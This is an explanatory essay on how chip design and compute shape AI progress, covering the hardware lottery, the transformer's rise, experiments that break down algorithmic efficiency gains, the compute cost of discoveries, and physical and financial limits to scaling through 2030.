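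Software adds to the effect. Programmers write tuned routines, called kernels, for the operations that most networks use. A researcher whose method needs a different operation gets slow code, so experiments take longer and the results look worse. This gives the researcher a reason to return to the standard method, and the more people use that method, the stronger the case for building the next chip around it.

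Barham and Isard describe meeting this problem in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). They were working on capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017 as an alternative to convolutional networks. Each capsule outputs a short list of numbers describing part of an image, such as its position and size, and sends this output to the higher-level capsules that best agree with it. In principle, this lets the network assemble parts into whole objects.

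Barham and Isard found that convolutional capsules ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on accelerators, because no kernel existed for them. They tried tools that generate kernels automatically, but after an hour's search the code generated for an ordinary convolution was still eight times slower than it should have been. In another test, a tool beat hand-tuned CUDA code but took about 17 minutes to find a solution for one routine, and a network may need many. The best practical method was to build capsules out of operations that existing software supported, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as necessary. This is a serious slowdown on chips that already spend much of their time waiting for memory.

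In 2026 *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* called software the largest practical barrier to chips other than GPUs. It argues that rival designs lag mainly because their compilers and kernels are immature, and that CUDA's long head start protects NVIDIA. Engineers are building portable compilers that would let one program run well on many chips, but these are not yet mature.

Capsule networks nevertheless seem to have failed because of their own flaws. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues trained 121 versions on small images. In a typical five-layer network, most capsules in the middle layers sent their output to fewer than two of the 16 capsules above, whatever the image showed. The network was therefore not assembling different parts into different objects. Gradients also shrank so much that many capsules stopped working,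 leaving only about 6 of 16 active in one layer.

Slow kernels cannot explain these failures, which appeared in networks small enough to train easily. The best capsule network on ImageNet identified 60.07% of images with a single guess, against about 76% for the ResNet-50 that Goyal and colleagues trained in 2017. Hooker claims only that the difficulty of testing capsules is a warning, not that they were the future of computer vision. Barham and Isard's measurements support the claim that it is a warning.

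### Why the transformer suits GPUs

Before 2017 most translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. After each token, the network updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, using the previous state and the new token. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this is hard to run in parallel because each state depends on the one before it. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in order, and backpropagation takes another 1,000, however many processors are available. A GPU can process many texts at once, but long texts use so much memory that only a few fit in a batch.

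*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed dropping recurrence partly because it limits parallel computation. The paper's transformer uses attention, which compares every token with every other token to decide how much each should influence the rest. A GPU can make all the comparisons in one matrix multiplication, so the number of sequential steps in a layer does not depend on the length of the text.

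The drawback is that attention needs more arithmetic than recurrence on long texts. For a text of n tokens, each represented by d numbers, an attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations, while a recurrent layer takes on the order of nd². Vaswani and colleagues used d = 512. With that value, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence on a sentence of 50 tokens (1.3 million against 13 million). On a text of 5,000 tokens it needs about ten times as many, but a parallel chip may still finish the attention layer sooner.

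They also chose the form of attention with existing code in mind. An older form, additive attention, compares tokens with a small neural network, while the transformer multiplies two lists of numbers and adds up the products. The two need similar amounts of arithmetic in theory, but the transformer's version is much faster in practice because programmers had already optimised matrix multiplication. It did worse than additive attention when the lists were long, so Vaswani and colleagues divided each result by the square root of the list's length. This is Hooker's mechanism on a small scale, since the designers chose the faster option and then repaired its weakness.

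But speed on a GPU cannot be the whole reason for the transformer's success. Convolutional translation networks had also removed the sequential steps of recurrent networks. One of them, ConvS2S, scored 25.16 on a standard English-to-German test, while the smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a third of the training compute. Hardware can explain why recurrent networks lost, but the transformer also translated better than ConvS2S, which suited GPUs too.

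The transformer's spread to other fields is harder to judge. Researchers now use it for sound and for images, which they cut into square patches and treat as a sequence. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, attributes this spread to the economics of GPUs and argues that networks should have differently structured parts, as the brain does. The brain does have such parts, but that does not show that artificial networks would work better with them.

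### State-space models, diffusion and sparse networks

Designers of more recent alternatives have mostly adapted them to the chips. State-space models, such as Mamba, carry a running summary from token to token as recurrent networks do, but their update rule is simple enough for a GPU to process a whole training text in parallel. Mamba's second version also restricted the rule so that matrix multiplication could handle more of the computation. Hardware influenced which version of these models was developed, though it did not block them.

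Diffusion language models start with random or blank text and revise many tokens at once over several passes. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), of Google DeepMind, warns in *Beyond Moore's Law* that chips built around transformers could push aside diffusion models even if those models would be better in the long run. There are reasons to doubt this. The network that does the revising is usually itself a transformer, so it uses the same kernels. A diffusion model that needs far fewer passes than there are tokens would also load its weights less often than a conventional model, which would suit a chip with limited memory bandwidth.

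Sparse networks are a better example for Hooker. Engineers can often remove a large share of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, a technique called pruning. Removing weights one by one leaves zeros scattered through each matrix, and in 2020 Hooker wrote that the chips and kernels of the time could not take advantage of them. She expected chips to adapt, and they partly have. The H100 can skip zeros, but only if they follow a regular pattern.

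DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture of experts, a form of sparsity that GPUs handle much better than scattered sparsity because it skips whole blocks of weights and the remaining weights still form full matrices. The success of blockwise sparsity is what one would expect if Hooker is right, though nobody has shown that scattered sparsity would have produced better models on chips designed for it.

### What would count as evidence

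Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Because researchers publish little about methods they have dropped, supporters of the hardware lottery argument can blame any failure on unsuitable chips, so the argument needs a test that could prove it wrong.

One way to test whether hardware has held a method back is to compare the FLOP it needs with the time it takes. Suppose the standard method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a given score and runs at 40% of a chip's peak speed. A rival needs half as many FLOP but runs at 4% of peak, because nobody has written good kernels for it. The rival has twice the algorithmic efficiency, yet its training run takes five times as long, and a researcher who looks only at training time will reject it. If better code or a different chip brought it up to 40% of peak, it would finish in half the time of the standard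 method. A method that needs more FLOP as well as more time is more likely to be a worse algorithm.

Additive attention comes closest to passing this test, since it needed about as much arithmetic as its rival and lost because it ran more slowly. Capsule networks fail it, because their accuracy was poor even when speed was not a problem. The test is unfair to new designs. Thousands of researchers have spent years improving the training of transformers, and a design that needs more FLOP today might need fewer after similar work.

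Chips change, which weakens the claim that hardware locks a method in. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, advise researchers to write algorithms for hardware that is still in development, because this helps create a market for it. Yazdanbakhsh cites bfloat16, the 16-bit number format used in Google's TPUs, as an example of chips and machine-learning software developing together. Tensor cores and 8-bit arithmetic followed a similar course. But all these changes sped up matrix multiplication, which neural networks already used. They show that chip companies respond to successful methods, whereas Hooker is concerned with methods that have not yet had a chance to succeed. Yazdanbakhsh adds that a chip takes two to three years to develop, while algorithms can change in weeks or months.

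Old ideas that succeed on new hardware are better evidence for a lottery. Saphra and colleagues describe a case in machine translation, where Google and others had built systems on statistics about short phrases. These systems improved for a decade as data and computing power grew. In 1997, researchers had proposed translating with two neural networks, one to read the sentence and one to write the translation, but the idea went mostly unused until 2013, when GPUs were powerful enough for researchers to revive it. Neural systems swept the field's annual contests within about two years, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016.

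Even this case is mixed, because researchers also improved the method after reviving it, most notably by adding attention. It also gives no evidence about ideas that never returned. To find those, researchers would have to write well-tuned code for rejected methods and time them on several kinds of chip. In 2020 Hooker wrote that no cheap and easy tools existed for comparing an algorithm's speed on different hardware.

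## Whether algorithmic gains depend on compute

Neural translation was mostly unused from 1997 until GPUs made it practical. If most large algorithmic gains depend on compute in this way, hardware also determines how fast algorithms improve, and estimates that count the two separately attribute to algorithms progress that came from compute. Researchers could keep improving models without more chips if the gains are just as large with little compute. This is the main point of disagreement between the rival views, and several groups have run experiments to test it since 2025.

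An improvement can be measured by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to match the benefit. An improvement is compute-dependent if this gain appears, or grows, only at large compute. Such an improvement may still have been discovered with little compute, though papers on the subject often conflate the compute needed to benefit from a change with the compute needed to discover it.

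### The transformer's growing lead

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain that Anson Ho and colleagues estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. They work at MIT FutureTech, the group behind the essay on Claude Shannon, and so belong to the side that credits hardware. They began with a transformer of 3.6 million weights, undid one modern feature at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss on unseen text.

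| Modern feature | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW update rule | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sine-wave encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

The gains were also smaller in combination. If single gains multiplied, four of the changes that separate a 2017-style transformer from a modern one should together have given a 3.55-fold gain, but the fitted curves showed only 1.33-fold. Going from an LSTM (long short-term memory network, the standard recurrent network before the transformer) to a modern transformer should have given 21.7-fold but gave 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare measuring a single change to putting a Model T engine into a modern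 car. The car would run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates the modern engine's contribution. The combined figures are rough, since individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9 instead of 1.33 and 7.9.

To see what happens as compute grows, they then trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They estimated that no model could get the loss below 1.9, because text is not perfectly predictable, and subtracted that amount from every loss. The remaining loss fell as a power of compute, A × C^(−α). The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster. At a remaining loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at the harder target of 2.5 it needed 29 times as much.

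The gap grows because the two exponents differ. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39, which is 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase. The harder target takes the transformer about 27 times as much compute as the easier one, so the ratio rises by a factor of 27 to the power 0.39, or 3.6, from 7.9 to about 29.

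The other changes, by contrast, saved about the same fraction of the compute across the range of sizes Gundlach and colleagues tested. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, and switching the update rule barely changed the exponent.

### The Chinchilla rebalancing

The other compute-dependent change is in how developers split a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, so doubling the number of weights on a fixed budget means halving the number of tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into size, with weights growing as compute to the power 0.73 and tokens to the power 0.27. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally. The new rule is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained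 to demonstrate it.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the rules at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical notable model's compute in 2023. They calculated loss with the DeepMind team's formula, 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens, which is too little text for the model to make use of its size. Chinchilla's rule gives a model of about 6 billion weights trained on 370 billion tokens, and would reach the same loss as Kaplan's with 3.7 times less compute.

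The gain from Chinchilla's rule depends heavily on the amount of training compute. By the same formula, Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules are equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP and differ by 1.2-fold at 10²⁰, but by more than 40-fold at 10²⁵. The 3.7-fold figure also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, and outsiders don't know what recipe they used for many models.

### Where the 3,360-fold total comes from

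Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and multiplied the gains together. For mixture of experts, they relied on other studies to estimate a 2-fold gain. The table again compares the gains in doublings, which can be added. Percentages would add up to more than 100%, since removing the Chinchilla gain would cut the total by 73% and removing the transformer would cut it by more than 99%.

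| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Component changes and mixture of experts | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total (rounded) | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The two compute-dependent changes make up 88% of the doublings. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better training data, better tokenization or many small improvements could account for the difference.

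Algorithmic progress looks much slower with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over ten years. Algorithms have clearly outpaced chips only for developers with large budgets.

This also makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the method chosen for comparison. For a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last, algorithmic efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, assuming a constant 2-fold gain over them. Part of what earlier studies recorded as a steady stream of new ideas may be one idea from 2017, the transformer, whose advantage grew each year as more compute was used for training.

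Mixture of experts may also belong with the compute-dependent changes. Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), cites two studies that found its gain grows with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Using 7 instead of 2 for this gain would raise the total above to about 12,000 and the compute-dependent share to 97%.

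### Extrapolating from 29 million weights

This evidence comes from very small models, and the final experiments took eight V100 GPUs three days. Ho (2026) points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the total depends on extending a line by five powers of ten. Even the 29-fold gap appears to come from a fitted line, because by the published fit an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the harder target, whereas training the largest LSTM on the planned 40 tokens per weight takes only about 10¹⁷.

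A small error in the slope greatly changes the total over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they kept the fitted coefficients fixed instead. The two compute-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the finding that they dominate is much more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

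The slopes could be wrong even if they fit the data well. Researchers have tuned LSTMs far less than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that people long thought plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for transformers, until someone found good settings for it. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, but two other studies, from 2017 and 2022, found that the slope hardly changed between network designs.

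Ho raises a different objection. In February 2026 he wrote that AI systems had improved a great deal over the previous year while training compute had grown little, so gains that depend on growing compute cannot explain the improvement. He suspects better data is a more likely explanation. He guesses that total progress, including the training that follows pretraining, is about 10-fold a year (80% range 2 to 50), far above the 2.1-fold a year implied by Gundlach's total.

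### Bias in the 22,000-fold estimate

The 22,000 estimate may itself be wrong. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that it assumes every developer had equally good algorithms in any given year. But some developers have better algorithms than others, and this affects how much data and compute they choose to use.

If the most skilled developers also train on the most data, the statistical fit overestimates the effect of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If skilled developers train on less data because they can win with a modest budget, the errors are reversed. Whitfill tested this by simulation, using the real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

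One clue suggests, though not conclusively, that the original 2024 study overstated progress. Its fit divides the yearly improvement in loss by β, which describes how fast loss falls as data grows. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while the study's estimate was about 0.04. If the experimental value is right, the study's yearly rate is about nine times too high.

Cutting the rate ninefold would shrink the total gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold, because the total compounds the rate over about a decade. The total of 22,000 is about e to the power 10, and dividing the exponent by nine leaves e to the power 1.1. Threefold must be too low, since Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a 7.9-fold gain on tiny models, without counting better data. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and Ho and colleagues had already offered another reason for the low β, the large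 scale of the models in their data. Whitfill's correction still weakens the claim that some mechanism must exist to fill the gap between small-scale experiments and 22,000.

### Other experiments on small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether restricting a country's access to chips would stop its algorithms from improving. They trained a small GPT-2-style model in two sizes for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full run, and compared how many steps each modified version needed to reach the loss of the unmodified one. A gain below 1 means the modification made training less efficient.

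| Change | About 50 million weights | About 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues class the first three changes as compute-independent. FlashAttention reorders the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data, which cut training time by 22–34% without reducing FLOP. Multi-query attention lets parts of the attention calculation share stored information, mainly to speed up inference, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both made the small network worse and had little net effect on the larger one. This fits compute-dependence, although neither produced a gain.

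People usually quote the 3.5-fold gain. The paper reports it for a model of 50 million weights, but Josephson, who co-wrote the paper, attached it to a model of 165 million weights in his summary for Epoch AI. The difference matters because the gain fell by nearly half when the network doubled in size. The supposedly compute-independent changes may therefore contribute even less to very large models, but it is hard to be sure with only two sizes and unfinished training runs.

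For the transformer, Sanderson and colleagues used published results to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain (Josephson gives 10 to 50). The 50 comes from comparing a large transformer with an ensemble of convolutional networks whose outputs are averaged. This comparison favors the transformer because every network in the ensemble has to be trained. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent changes supplied perhaps 99% of the historical gain. Counting the paper's gains in doublings gives 86–89%, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found. The agreement is partly luck, since the two teams disagree about how large the gain from mixture of experts was and whether it depended on compute.

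*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested training data alongside network design. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The newest recipe and newest data together gave about 15-fold, a third of the product of the separate gains. That is 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate in the 2024 study.

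Patel and Han still think model research mattered, mainly because it made large runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory. Small experiments can't show this benefit. They also suspect that filtering data matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. If they are right, the 12 for data would shrink with scale while the 3.7 for model research would grow.

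Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a figure that favours algorithms. The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs explains none of this. Training time also falls when programmers get more speed out of a chip, so the saving in FLOP was probably smaller. But 700 is very hard to reconcile with the 1.33-fold that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the design changes since 2017. Engineers working for years on one small target evidently find savings that a test of a few famous components misses.

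### How much compute the discoveries took

None of these experiments measures how much compute it took to find the ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated this for 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each, he added up the FLOP of every experiment in the original paper and estimated the combined speed of the chips the researchers used. The last column below converts that speed into an equivalent number of H100s.

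| Innovation | FLOP in the original experiments | Chip speed (trillion FLOP/s) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splitting text into tokens) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (a form of normalisation) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 2.6 |
| ZeRO (spreading a model's weights over many chips) | Negligible | 50,000 | 51 |

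Vaswani and colleagues developed the transformer on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. It accounts for most of the doublings in Gundlach's reconstruction, yet it is among the innovations on the list that took the least compute to develop. ZeRO's inventors, by contrast, needed many chips at once but hardly any training. A quarter of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked in a few test steps.

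Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a government cap on researchers' compute. A cap at either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s would have ruled out about half. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He favours giving up some speed in AI development for safety, so he would have preferred a different result.

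The estimate could be too low or too high. Researchers under a cap would have used their compute more sparingly, so more than half might have survived. But Barnett counts only published experiments, and leaves out the failures, the earlier work each paper built on and the later, larger runs that showed an idea still worked at scale. He also gives all 36 equal weight, although one may be a hundred times as important as another.

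Failed experiments could account for most research compute. By an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The compute used by published experiments has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year excluding negligible ones, much faster than chips got cheaper. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The largest training runs have grown faster still, at 4- to 5-fold a year, so the experiments behind new ideas have shrunk relative to the models that use those ideas.

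### Whether small experiments predict large ones

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without new hardware. Sceptics say no, because testing an idea properly takes an experiment close in size to the largest models, and a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a laboratory's compute. He adds that the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

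The sceptics' case can be written as a formula that economists use for factories. If K is compute, L is research labour and Y is the pace of progress, then Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where α sets the relative importance of the two inputs and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero and compute is fixed, the pace has a ceiling however much labour is added. If α is one half and ρ is −0.4, about the value for American manufacturing, the ceiling is roughly six times today's pace. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace, and if ρ is zero there is no ceiling. Davidson thinks ρ for research lies between −0.2 and zero, because researchers can redesign experiments, stop bad ones early and run smaller ones, which a washing-machine factory can't do.

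Data alone don't settle this disagreement, because estimates of ρ depend on an assumption about how well small experiments predict large ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that labour could readily replace compute in their basic model, but not when they assumed that research needs experiments at frontier scale.

Josephson grants Davidson's point but thinks it overlooks how much the meaning of "small" has changed. A small experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers can get. Davidson's appeal to history, written before Gundlach's paper came out, also relied on measured progress holding steady. But if much of that progress came from scaling up the transformer, new ideas could have become scarcer without the measured rate falling.

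Small experiments have sometimes misled people. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Ho. Tillman cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. Kaplan's rule is the most serious example. Later researchers traced the error partly to his team's use of small models, and developers who followed the rule at larger scale would have wasted most of their compute.

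The opposite mistake, missing an idea because it looks poor in small models, is harder to document because researchers don't write up ideas they failed to notice. Tillman argues that more compute makes this mistake less common, because the advantage of a compute-dependent idea grows with scale, so a clumsy first version can eventually beat a carefully tuned rival. He suggests that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so easily that someone would soon find it.

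Gundlach's own experiments partly support Davidson. The transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, and eight old GPUs were enough to show that the lines for the two architectures had different slopes. A laboratory that ran every new design at several small sizes and compared the slopes would have had good reason to scale up the transformer, but it could not have predicted whether the eventual gain would be 500-fold or 35,000-fold.

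It remains uncertain how fast algorithms would improve if training compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating by itself in that case. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research effort, the gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 6.5, which converts algorithmic efficiency into index points. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both grown about threefold a year. Each extra point would then have to make research 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, based on Anthropic staff reports of a fourfold speed-up after the models had gained 16 points, and they consider even that too high.

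The threefold rate, however, comes from years in which training compute was also growing fast, a problem that Cunningham and colleagues set aside in their calculation. They read Gundlach's results as showing progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If 1.5-fold is the right rate when training compute is fixed, the return to research drops to 0.37, and each point would have to make research about 42% more productive.

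## Whether compute can keep growing

If compute stops growing, it will matter a great deal how fast algorithms improve on a fixed stock of chips. In 2020 Thompson and colleagues argued that growth would soon have to slow, because each further gain in accuracy takes so much more compute than the last. Developers have since increased the compute in their largest training runs more than a thousandfold. The 2020 argument still deserves attention, but people now point to more concrete limits: money, electricity, and the production of chips and memory.

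### Why flexible models need so much compute

Thompson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation in which a quantity depends on 10 of 1,000 measurable variables. An analyst who knows which 10 matter needs 15 observations to predict the quantity to a certain accuracy. An analyst who doesn't know, and fits all 1,000 at once, needs 1,500. Adding a penalty that pushes useless variables toward zero, called regularisation, cuts that number to 175. An expert who picks nine of the right variables and one wrong one does well at first, but stops improving because the tenth relevant variable never enters the model.

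Regularisation reduces the data needed much more than the computation. Each observation still contains 1,000 numbers, so 175 observations make a table of 175,000 numbers, compared with 150 for the analyst who knows the answer. The regularised method needs about 12 times as many observations as the analyst but processes more than 1,000 times as many numbers.

Neural networks resemble the regularised method. They often have far more weights than training examples, and stopping gradient descent early acts as the penalty. To keep that flexibility, the number of weights must grow in proportion to the data. Training compute is proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of examples, so it grows with the square of the amount of data. In theory, error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times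 the data and 16 times the compute, so compute rises with at least the fourth power of performance, measured as the inverse of the error rate.

### The ninth power

In published results, compute rose faster with performance than the theory predicted. Of the five tasks covered by the 1,058 papers, image recognition on ImageNet had the most data, and there compute rose with about the ninth power of performance. Halving the error therefore takes about 500 times as much compute, since two to the ninth power is 512. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, so the true multiple could be anywhere from about 130 to 15,000.

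That estimate counts only the arithmetic in one pass through a network. Thompson and colleagues also estimated the compute used in the whole training effort, by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and the training time. This gave an exponent of about 14, which means that halving the error would take 16,000 times as much compute. In a 2021 article quoted by Mind Matters (2021), the same team noted that NASNet-A, a 2018 network, had halved AlexNet's error rate with more than 1,000 times the compute, an increase that lies between the two central estimates.

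In 2020 the best system misclassified 11.5% of ImageNet photographs when given one guess for each. Training it took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. Thompson and colleagues calculated that an error rate of 5% would take 10²⁸ FLOP, 100,000 times as much, and cost about $100 billion.

The factor of 100,000 depends on the steeper exponent. Cutting the error 2.3-fold takes about 116,000 times as much compute if the exponent is 14, but only about 1,800 times as much if it is nine. A curve in which compute rises exponentially fitted the data about equally well and gave a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP. The data showed that large gains would need far more compute, but left the amount uncertain by many powers of ten. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to use this much compute, and offered the figures as a measure of how much more efficient deep learning would have to become.

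### How the forecast has held up

No model has reached a 5% error rate on the original test. The lowest on OpenCodePapers' leaderboard *Image classification on ImageNet* is 9.0% (91.0% accuracy), which a model called CoCa achieved in May 2022. CoCa was still first on another leaderboard, CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1K*, in 2026. The error rate therefore fell by 2.5 percentage points in two years and then stopped falling.

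Faulty labels explain part of this. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 test photographs from 625 of the 1,000 categories. For about 14% of them, the original label was not among the correct ones. A perfect classifier would therefore score at most about 86% on the original labels, yet the model EVA-02 scores 90.1%. It can only do this because it learned the labellers' habits from the training photographs, and some of any further gain toward 95% would come from reproducing more of their mistakes.

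EVA-02 also scores 90.0% on the corrected labels, so better labels do not settle the question. The corrections contain errors too. When annotators rechecked photographs on which the answer from GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, differed from theirs, they adopted or added its answer in about half the cases. The best models score above 95% on some other corrected versions of the test.

Nobody has trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶, which is a twentieth of that but 5,000 times as much as the best image classifier of 2020 used. Developers put the extra compute into language models, which can do many things that people pay for. These models are still worse than specialized image classifiers at sorting photographs. GPT-4o scores 76% on the original ImageNet labels and 82% on the corrected ones.

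Thompson and colleagues were right that progress on a fixed test depends heavily on compute and becomes very expensive, but wrong about how soon the expense would hold the field back. They gave a model that cost millions of dollars as an extreme example, and companies now spend hundreds of millions.

The 5% target has also become cheaper. At FutureTech's 2026 price, 10²⁸ FLOP costs about $10 billion, a tenth of the original figure. Thompson and colleagues also estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth ten times as much compute. If that rate held for six years, the target would now take about 10²⁶ FLOP and $105 million. They doubted that the rate applied to the very best results. The lack of a new ImageNet record in four years somewhat supports that doubt, though few developers have had a reason to spend $105 million on the test.

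### When training would cost more than the world produces

Growth in spending has to slow eventually. Brown and Fogelson of MIT FutureTech calculate that if spending on frontier training runs kept growing as it has, it would exceed world output by 2040. They estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $105 million. The world's annual output is about $120 trillion, just over a million times as much. Training costs would reach that level in 11 years at the 3.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, or in 16 years at the 2.4-fold rate that Cottier and colleagues found.

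This arithmetic gives a latest possible date, but growth could slow much sooner. Brown and Fogelson describe three possible futures:

- AI that transforms the economy needs only a few more tenfold increases in compute, and investors pay for one last push without demanding immediate returns.
- No such AI arrives soon, but better models earn enough for spending to keep rising fairly quickly, in line with the returns.
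- The next breakthrough is many tenfold increases away and larger models do not pay for themselves, so developers have to wait decades for cheaper hardware.

If compute grew only as fast as hardware efficiency, which improves about 1.4-fold a year, a tenfold increase would take about seven years. At the recent fivefold annual growth, it takes 17 months.

### Power and chips up to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times the largest known today, would probably be feasible.

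| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

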